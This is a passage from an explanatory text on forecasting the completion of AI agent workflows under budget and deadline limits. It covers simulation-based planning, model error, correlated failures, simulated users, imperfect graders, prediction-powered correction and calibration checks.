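Wang and colleagues tested the planner on two sets of workflows. ProofFlow contains 103 mathematical proofs divided into steps. For each step, one model translates the statement into the language of Lean, a program that checks proofs, and another writes the proof. CodeFlow contains 462 programming problems divided into functions that call one another. The planner could choose among three pairs of models for ProofFlow and four models for CodeFlow. The budgets were $0.05, $1 and $20, and the deadlines ranged from 1 to 120 minutes.

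One of the two competing methods divided the budget equally among the subtasks before starting. The other launched a fixed number of attempts at each ready subtask and repeated them after a failure. Portfolio planning had the highest completion rate at all three budgets, and its lead was largest on workflows with many subtasks and tight limits. Some of that lead probably comes from mixing models, because its completion rate fell when Wang and colleagues restricted the planner to one model. Each competing method used one model throughout, though they reported the method's best result across all the models. A comparison with a method that matched models to subtasks without simulating would have shown more clearly what simulation adds.

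They also varied the number of simulations on ProofFlow. The second column of the table gives the guarantee for one decision with 144 pairs.

| Simulations per pair | 2ε | Completed with $1 and 5 minutes | Planning time | Completed with $20 and 120 minutes | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | above 1 | 60.8% | 2.3 s | 94.7% | 4.8 s |
| 32 | 0.74 | 64.0% | 3.9 s | 95.9% | 9.1 s |
| 64 | 0.52 | 65.8% | 7.3 s | 96.4% | 17.6 s |
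| 128 | 0.37 | 67.2% | 14.1 s | 96.8% | 34.5 s |
| 256 | 0.26 | 67.6% | 27.7 s | 96.9% | 67.0 s |

The paper gives two planning times for 64 simulations. The time is 4.3 seconds in its runtime analysis, for the $20 budget and 120-minute deadline, and 17.6 seconds in its comparison of simulation counts. The table uses only the planning times from the comparison, because it covers every number of simulations.

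With 16 simulations, the guarantee is uninformative because it allows an error of at least 1, and no two probabilities can differ by more than that. Even so, with the loose limits, the planner completed only 2.2 percentage points fewer workflows using 16 simulations than using 256. If planning time kept growing in proportion to the number of simulations, the 6,927 simulations per pair needed to guarantee an error of at most 0.05 would take about half an hour.

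The guarantee is much weaker than the results partly because it covers the worst case, in which the planner overestimates the chosen pair and underestimates the best one, both by the full ε. It also assumes the variance of a fair coin. For an action with a completion probability of 0.97, the true standard error is only about a third of what this assumption gives.

The planner also tends to confuse only actions that are nearly equal, and such mistakes do little harm, as in a choice between two workflows. By Hoeffding's inequality, an action whose chance of success is 0.3 below the best action's has at most a 0.3 percent chance of matching the best action's success rate over 64 simulations of each. Confusing two policies that favor the same action does no harm, because the planner never commits to either policy.

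Replanning also limits the damage from a poor choice. If the planner launches too few attempts and they all fail, it can launch more at the next step if enough money and time remain. This is probably why 16 simulations did so well with $20 and two hours. With $1 and five minutes, the planner has less chance to recover from failed attempts, and going from 16 to 256 simulations raised the completion rate by 6.8 points. With $0.05 and one minute, the planner could take so few actions that the number of simulations hardly affected the completion rate, which stayed between 19.9 and 20.5 percent.

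Planning time also matters when the deadline is short. The algorithm subtracts the time that actions take but not the time the planner spends simulating. With $1 and five minutes, going from 64 to 256 simulations raises the completion rate by 1.8 points but adds about 20 seconds of planning. Extending the deadline from five to ten minutes raises the rate by 13.9 points, or nearly one point for every 20 seconds, so counting the planning time would cancel about half of the 1.8-point gain.

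In all these tests, the planner's simulations drew on the same records as the executions used to score it, so its success rates were exactly right. Random errors in those rates lowered the completion rate by up to 6 points.

### Forecasting whether the plan will succeed

Before starting a workflow, a user may want to know how likely it is to finish in time. The planner's score for its first action is a poor estimate of this probability because it has two errors that need not cancel. The score is the highest of many noisy estimates, so the winner's curse makes it too high. It is also calculated as if a fixed policy will make all later decisions, which makes it too low when replanning would do better.

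Wang and colleagues therefore make the forecast with separate simulations. Each one starts with the full budget and deadline and runs the complete planner, including the simulations it would make before every decision. The forecast is the share of these runs that finish within both limits. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 runs are enough to estimate the chance of finishing to within 0.05 at 95 percent confidence. This margin covers the whole execution, unlike the guarantee for a single decision.

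The forecast takes much longer to compute than a decision. If planning one complete execution takes 17.6 seconds, 738 executions would take about 3.6 hours when run one after another. They can run in parallel, and the user can compute the forecast before the time limit starts running. Using fewer simulations per decision would save time, but the forecast would then apply to a planner that also used fewer.

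A user can repeat the forecast for several budgets and deadlines to see which limit to relax. The ProofFlow averages for 64 simulations per pair show how much the choice can matter.

| Budget | Completed within 15 minutes | Completed within 120 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | 64.5% | 64.6% |
| $1 | 82.8% | 86.6% |
| $20 | 84.7% | 96.4% |

With a budget of five cents, more time barely helps because the money runs out first. Raising the budget from $1 to $20 adds 1.9 points with a 15-minute limit and 9.8 points with a two-hour limit.

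Asking the agent for a forecast would take less compute than simulation, but the answers are unreliable. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded runs by five models in four test environments, including software repair and warehouse management. After each step, they asked the model either to give a range for the budget it still needed or to declare the task impossible. In every environment, every model underestimated the budget it needed more often than it overestimated it. On software repair, the ranges contained the actual amount between 6.5 and 44.3 percent of the time, depending on the model. In runs that eventually failed, the models still rated the task as feasible more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget. Newer models have since replaced these five and may do better.

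Even these late warnings let Lin and colleagues save 28 to 64 percent of the tokens in failed runs by stopping runs that the model had declared impossible, although the success rate fell by 1.6 to 4.2 points. Portfolio planning could also use its simulations to decide when to stop. If an action and a policy fail in all 64 simulations, the rule of three puts an upper bound of about 5 percent on that pair's chance of success, and a user might prefer to keep the remaining money. The published algorithm has no such stopping rule and continues until the workflow is complete or it cannot afford another action.

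## Errors that more simulation cannot remove

An estimate from simulation can miss the real completion probability for two reasons. Write p_sim for the completion probability of the simulated workflow and p_real for that of the real one. Then

p̂ − p_real = (p̂ − p_sim) + (p_sim − p_real)

Adding simulated runs reduces *sampling error*, which comes from the finite number of runs, but does not change *model error*, which comes from differences between the simulation and reality.

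In the $5 workflow, the subtasks succeed with chances 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If the records behind the simulation come from slightly easier tasks, the simulation might use 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75 instead. Its completion probability is then

0.95 × 0.85 × 0.75 × (1 + 0.45 + 0.145) = 0.966

while the real one is still 0.932. The model error is 0.034. By Hoeffding's inequality, the half-width of a 95 percent interval falls below 0.034 after about 1,600 simulations, and from then on the interval misses the real value more often than not. After 10,000 simulations, it extends from about 0.952 to 0.980. A million simulations would only narrow it further around 0.966. Tighter intervals reach this point sooner. With the normal approximation, it takes only about 110 simulations.

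### From errors in single steps to an error in the whole

A user who knows roughly how wrong the subtask rates might be can bound the error in the completion probability. The bound comes from comparing two hypothetical simulations that use the same random numbers, one with the true rates and one with the assumed rates. An attempt ends differently in the two only if its random number falls between the true rate and the assumed one. If each assumed rate is off by at most 0.05, the chance of this is at most 0.05 per attempt. Until it happens, both simulations are in the same state. A $5 budget allows at most five attempts, so by the union bound, the chance that the simulations ever differ is at most 5 × 0.05 = 0.25. The two completion probabilities therefore differ by at most 0.25.

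In general, if a workflow takes at most H steps and the chance of each step's outcome is off by at most γ, then

|p_sim − p_real| ≤ H × γ

Wang and colleagues' version for workflows with parallel subtasks also multiplies γ by the number of subtasks attempted at once.

The limit of 0.25 is more than seven times the actual error of 0.034. It is calculated as if every changed attempt changed the final result, but the agent can usually retry. The chance of completing the workflow is 0.946 if the first attempt succeeds and 0.806 if it fails. An error of 0.05 in that attempt's success rate therefore changes the estimated chance of completion by only 0.05 × 0.14 = 0.007. A $3 budget leaves no money for retries, and the limit of 0.15 is much closer to the actual error of 0.102.

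As with pass@k, launching many parallel attempts can magnify a small error in the estimated success rate. If the true rate is 1 percent but the rate estimated from the records is 2 percent, the simulated chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds is 0.73 instead of 0.47.

### What wrong rates do to a planner

For the planner that simulates the workflow before each step, Wang and colleagues extend their guarantee to allow for model error. Let β be the largest model error in the completion probability of any pair of an action and a policy. Then, with confidence 1 − δ,

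Q(chosen) ≥ Q(best) − 2ε − 2β

The simulation may overrate the chosen pair by β and underrate the best pair by β, so β appears twice. Running more simulations reduces ε but not β. With 6,927 simulations of each of 144 pairs, 2ε is 0.05. If β is 0.034, model error can add a further loss of 0.067, which is already larger than 2ε.

A planner often makes the right choice despite errors that make its forecast inaccurate. In the earlier example with a three-hour deadline, the planner correctly makes one attempt at the first subtask and has a 0.786 chance of completing the workflow. If it uses the inflated rates, it estimates that chance as 0.871 with one attempt and 0.636 with two. It therefore still chooses one attempt, but its forecast is 8 percentage points too high.

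Wang and colleagues tested how errors in success rates affect decisions on the ProofFlow workflows. They added random noise to the rates that the planner saw but drew the outcomes from the original records. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, the completion rate fell by 2.1 points with a 10-minute deadline and 0.7 points with a 120-minute one. With a standard deviation of 0.2, it fell by 4.0 and 1.7 points. The largest loss was 6.01 points, at a standard deviation of 0.3, which typically makes a rate of 0.5 appear to be between 0.2 and 0.8. Noise in the recorded output lengths did less harm.

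These losses are small for such large errors, but the noise was independent for each model-subtask pair, so some of the errors cancelled. An error that favors one model on every subtask would not cancel. The experiment also measured only how many workflows the planner completed, not how accurate its forecasts were.

The original records are also a sample. If the three rates in the $5 workflow came from 512 attempts each, their standard errors would be 0.013, 0.018 and 0.020, and the estimated completion probability would have a standard error of 0.009. Simulating the workflow about 750 times gives a sampling error of the same size. With more runs than that, most of the error comes from the records, and even unlimited runs would leave a margin of about ±0.018 at 95 percent confidence. Simulation also cannot reveal a type of failure that is missing from the records. A failure that affects one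 attempt in 1,000 has a 60 percent chance of not appearing in 512 attempts.

### Subtasks that fail together

The simulations also assume that attempts succeed or fail independently. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested this assumption on retail and financial tasks using two agents, one of which passed its work to the other. Both agents used the same 24-billion-parameter model, and ordinary code graded each agent on 6,000 tasks.

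| Outcome | If failures were independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents fail | 14.6% | 36.3% |
| Both agents succeed | 38.1% | 59.7% |
| At least one agent succeeds | 85.4% | 63.7% |

When either agent failed, both failed 90 percent of the time. Treating their failures as independent therefore underestimates the success rate of a workflow that needs both agents and greatly overestimates that of one that uses the second agent as a backup. The first agent's mistakes may explain part of this overlap by spoiling the second agent's input. But when two agents with the same model worked without seeing each other's output, both still failed on 83 to 85 percent of the tasks where either did. In the handoff, giving the second agent a different model lowered the figure from 90 percent to between 74 and 79 percent. Whether the other model came from the same company made no consistent difference.

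Each task ran once, so the data cannot show how much of this dependence arises because some tasks are hard for every agent. That part disappears if the simulation uses a separate success rate for each task, as Wang and colleagues' records do, but remains if a team forecasts a new workflow from average rates on similar past work.

In the $5 workflow, the third subtask's success rate of 0.7 could be an average over tasks. If the agent can always do the subtask on 70 percent of tasks and never on the rest, retrying it is useless, and the completion probability is 0.690 instead of 0.932. In a milder case, where the rate is 0.9 on half the tasks and 0.5 on the other half, the completion probability is 0.898.

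Fitting a statistical model of the dependence between subtasks can make matters worse. Bhardwaj and colleagues gave an example in which three subtasks each succeed 60 percent of the time and any two both succeed 46.5 percent of the time. A standard model fitted to these figures gives a 39.2 percent chance that all three succeed, but the true chance is 33.0 percent. They computed a 95 percent lower limit from the fitted model in 200 repetitions. The limit was at or below the true value 36 percent of the time with 250 runs, and only 1 percent with 2,000 runs. The safest remedy is to run the whole workflow for real and count how often it finishes, because this requires no assumption about how the subtasks are related.

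### Simulated users

When a language model plays the customer, its behavior is another source of model error. Zhou and colleagues had 451 people and 31 simulators play the customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, all with the same agent. The agent succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators than with people, probably because the simulators were easier customers. Only 1 percent of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29 percent of people's, and 49 percent were polite, compared with 15 percent. Simulators also tended to give more of the necessary details at once, so the agent had less to find out.

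In a trial on 50 tasks, telling a simulator to act more like a person made some of its habits more human, but the agent's success rates with the simulator moved further from its success rates with people.

The choice of simulator also affects the estimate. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer, and the agent's success rate on 115 retail tasks ranged from 67.0 to 75.9 percent. They then compared simulated customers with people in the United States on 18 tasks, which they had chosen so that the agent's average success rate with simulated customers was 50 percent. Its average with people was 45.2 percent, but larger differences in opposite directions partly cancel in that average. The agent succeeded with people 30.8 percent of the time on tasks where it had always failed with a simulated customer, and only 39.0 percent of the time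 on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60 percent.

Some of that pattern is probably chance, because each task's simulated rate came from five runs. An agent with a 30 percent chance of success on a task fails five times in a row about 17 percent of the time, so agents will tend to do better on tasks picked for having no successes when those tasks are tested again, even with the same simulator.

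The error also depends on who the users are. The agent succeeded with 50.6 percent of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent of speakers of African American Vernacular English, so a correction measured on one group could be wrong for the other.

### Graders that make mistakes

Even a real run gives the wrong score if the grader is wrong. On SWE-bench Verified, a program runs tests to decide whether an agent has fixed a software issue. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's software projects reviewed fixes that had passed. They didn't know which ones an AI had written, and METR adjusted the results for how often they rejected the original human fixes. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* puts the rejection rate at roughly half. In an earlier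 experiment, described in METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent passed the tests on 38 percent of issues, but none of the fixes that METR reviewed by hand were ready to use. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to finish one.

Graders also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 27.6 percent of the tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4 percent of the audited tasks, or about 16 percent of the benchmark, had tests that rejected working solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains that such tests can be too strict because programmers wrote them to check one particular change.

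In Zhou and colleagues' study, people judged the agent successful in 70.6 percent of the conversations that the automatic grader had failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33 percent of those it had passed. Neither the human judgments nor the grader's are a perfect standard. A customer, for example, may be satisfied without knowing that the agent changed the wrong record.

If the grader's error rates are known, a tester can correct for them. Let θ be the true success rate, q₁ the chance that the grader passes a success, and q₀ the chance that it fails a failure. The grader passes a share θq₁ of all runs correctly and a share (1 − θ)(1 − q₀) by mistake, so its pass rate g is

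g = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (g + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this correction since Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language models that grade other models' answers.

For example, a grader might pass 90 percent of successes and 30 percent of failures. The $5 workflow, whose true success rate is 0.932, would then have a pass rate of 0.932 × 0.9 + 0.068 × 0.3 = 0.859, which is too low. An agent that succeeds 30 percent of the time would have a pass rate of 0.48, which is far too high. The correction recovers the true rate in both cases: (0.859 − 0.3)/0.6 = 0.932 and (0.48 − 0.3)/0.6 = 0.30.

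In practice, the tester has to estimate q₀ and q₁ by checking some runs by hand. With m₁ checked successes, m₀ checked failures and n runs graded automatically, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

( g(1 − g)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Only the first term shrinks when the grader scores more runs. With 100 successes and 100 failures checked by hand, the 95 percent margin for the $5 workflow is ±0.09 however many runs the grader scores. Checking 200 randomly chosen runs by hand and ignoring the grader would give ±0.035. A grader that is right 98 percent of the time on both successes and failures would bring the corrected margin down to ±0.027. The correction is worthwhile only if the grader is accurate enough. Finding 100 failures of a workflow this reliable would also take about 1,500 runs.

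The denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1, measures how well the grader separates successes from failures. When it is 0.2, an error of 0.05 in the pass rate becomes an error of 0.25 in the estimate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the denominator can differ between the models being graded. On biology questions, the same grader had a denominator of 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for another's. Using one set of error rates for both models can then reverse a comparison. In one of Fiedler's tests, it produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

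### Computing environments

An agent's score also depends on the machine, network and services it uses. If the live system is slower than the test system, and 5 percent of attempts that would have succeeded time out, the subtask success rates fall to 0.855, 0.76 and 0.665, and the completion probability of the $5 workflow falls from 0.932 to 0.896. If an outage instead ruins 5 percent of whole runs, retrying doesn't help, and the completion probability falls from 0.932 to 0.886.

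The environment can also change during a test, so the runs no longer share one success probability. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, give the example of a robot tested while the sun is setting. They recommend writing down the starting conditions before testing. For a software agent, this record would include the time limit, the memory, the versions of its tools and the load on the services it calls. If conditions vary in real use, the test should vary them in the same proportions.

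### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

A tester who can afford a few real runs can use them to measure the simulation's error and subtract it. The method needs a collection of tasks. On n of them, chosen at random, the agent makes both a real and a simulated run. On N others, it makes only a simulated run. Let Ȳ be the real success rate on the n tasks, f̄ the simulated rate on the same tasks, and F the simulated rate on the N others. The combined estimate is

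Ȳ + λ(F − f̄)

The estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, even if the simulation is badly wrong, because F and f̄ have the same expected value. With λ = 1, the method is called *prediction-powered inference*, and the estimate is the simulated rate F plus the average difference between real and simulated outcomes. Choosing the λ that minimizes the variance gives a *control-variate* estimate, an older simulation technique.

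Writing Y and f for the real and simulated outcomes on one task, the variance is

Var(Y − λf)/n + λ² Var(f)/N

More simulated runs shrink only the second term. When N is much larger than n, the best λ is Cov(Y, f)/Var(f), which leaves a variance of about

(1 − ρ²) × Var(Y)/n

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated outcomes.

Suppose an agent makes one real run and one simulated run on each of 100 tasks. Both runs succeed on 72 tasks, only the simulated run on 10, only the real run on 2, and neither on 16. The real success rate is 0.74 and the simulated rate is 0.82, so the simulated rate is 0.08 too high on these tasks. On 10,000 other tasks, the simulated rate is 0.85. With λ = 1, the combined estimate is 0.85 − 0.08 = 0.77.

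| Data used | Estimate | 95 percent margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 real runs | 0.74 | ±0.086 |
| 10,000 simulated runs | 0.85 | ±0.007 |
| Both, with λ = 1 | 0.77 | ±0.066 |

The second row has the smallest margin, but that margin does not include model error. The combined estimate is as precise as one from about 167 real runs. Raising the number of simulated runs from 10,000 to a million would reduce its standard error only from 0.0339 to 0.0337. The correlation here is 0.67, and with the best λ of 0.77, the estimate would be as precise as one from about 181 real runs.

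The next table shows the best possible saving, with unlimited simulated runs and the ideal λ.

| Correlation between real and simulated outcomes | Real runs needed to match 100 without simulation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 75 |
| 0.7 | 51 |
| 0.9 | 19 |

With λ = 1, a poor simulation makes the estimate worse than one from real runs alone. If real and simulated outcomes have equal variances, this happens whenever their correlation is below 0.5.

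The correlation comes from differences between tasks. For example, a task that is hard in simulation may also be hard in reality. On a single task, real and simulated runs are independent draws, so simulation cannot reduce the number of real runs needed. Across tasks, simulating each task many times and using the average as f helps because it removes chance variation from the simulated results.

Robot tests provide the clearest measurements, since real trials are slow and the simulators are known to be imperfect. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) had a robot arm pick up and place objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They used λ = 1 and paired 60 real trials with simulations, then added hundreds more simulations. For one control program, the correlation was 0.72, and the method reduced the number of real trials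 needed by more than 25 percent. For a second program, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was more than 20 percent. When they left out one of the second program's starting positions, the correlation fell to −0.05 and simulation did not reduce the number of real trials needed.

At a correlation of 0.72, the table's formula would allow a saving of about 52 percent. Badithela and colleagues probably saved less because they did not tune λ and because they used intervals with guaranteed coverage for any number of trials. They also tested control-variate intervals that rely on an estimated variance, and found that coverage could fall as they added simulations.

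The additional simulations used objects from a digital library, because no large collection of real objects with matching digital models existed. If the library's objects are easier to pick up than the real ones, F and f̄ no longer have the same expected value, and the correction does not remove the resulting error. Someone testing an agent would make the same mistake if they paired real and simulated runs on customers' tasks, then added simulations of tasks that a language model had invented.

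The method also works for graders, with the grader's score in place of the simulated outcome. In the earlier example with 200 randomly chosen runs checked by hand, adding unlimited scores from the weaker grader reduces the margin from ±0.035 to about ±0.031. Fiedler found that this kind of estimate is more reliable than the Rogan-Gladen correction when the grader is poor. However, each agent being compared needs its own hand-checked runs.

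Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated customers for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks, both easy and hard, from every domain. If testers choose that set at random within each group, it can also supply the n paired runs.

### Checking forecasts against real completion rates

A forecast is *calibrated* if workflows that it gives an 80 percent chance of finishing really do finish 80 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues point out that their forecasts need this check against real executions. A team that uses forecasts can run the check on its ordinary work:

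1. Before each real execution, record the forecast, the budget and the deadline.
2. Afterward, record a 1 if the workflow finished within both limits and a 0 otherwise. Include the executions that someone stopped early.
3. Compare the number of successes with the sum of the forecasts.
4. Once there are enough executions, group them by forecast and compare the average forecast in each group with the observed success rate.

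Step 3 can detect general overconfidence quite soon. For example, 100 forecasts might add up to 86 expected successes when only 75 workflows finish. If the forecasts were right and the executions independent, the standard deviation of the number of successes would be at most √(100 × 0.86 × 0.14), or 3.5, so a shortfall of 11 would be very unlikely. Smaller errors take more executions to detect. If a forecast is 0.966 and the true probability is 0.932, it takes about 280 real executions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the error at the usual 5 percent significance level.

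Step 4 can reveal errors that cancel in the total, like those in Seshadri and colleagues' test. A common summary is the *expected calibration error*, the average absolute difference between the forecast and observed rates across groups, weighted by the number of executions in each. Even perfect forecasts would have a positive error on average, because observed rates vary by chance. With success rates near one half, this error would be about 0.09 with 20 executions in each group and about 0.03 with 200. Zhou and colleagues measured this baseline by comparing separate groups of people who had done the same tasks, and found an error of 0.081. The best simulator's error was 0.096, so on this measure it differed from people only slightly more than the groups of people differed from each other.

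Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. If half of a team's workflows always finish and the other half finish 50 percent of the time, a forecast of 75 percent for every workflow is calibrated but doesn't help the team decide which ones to start. The *Brier score*, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, is worse for this forecast (0.1875) than for one that gives each workflow its true probability (0.125).

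When the forecasts are off, the individual subtasks can help explain why. Each real execution includes several subtask attempts, so the team can compare each subtask's real success rate with its simulated rate. If one rate is wrong, updating it may be enough. If all the rates match but the workflow still finishes less often than forecast, the likely causes are subtasks that fail together or a wrong model of prices and delays. The team should test any correction on new executions.
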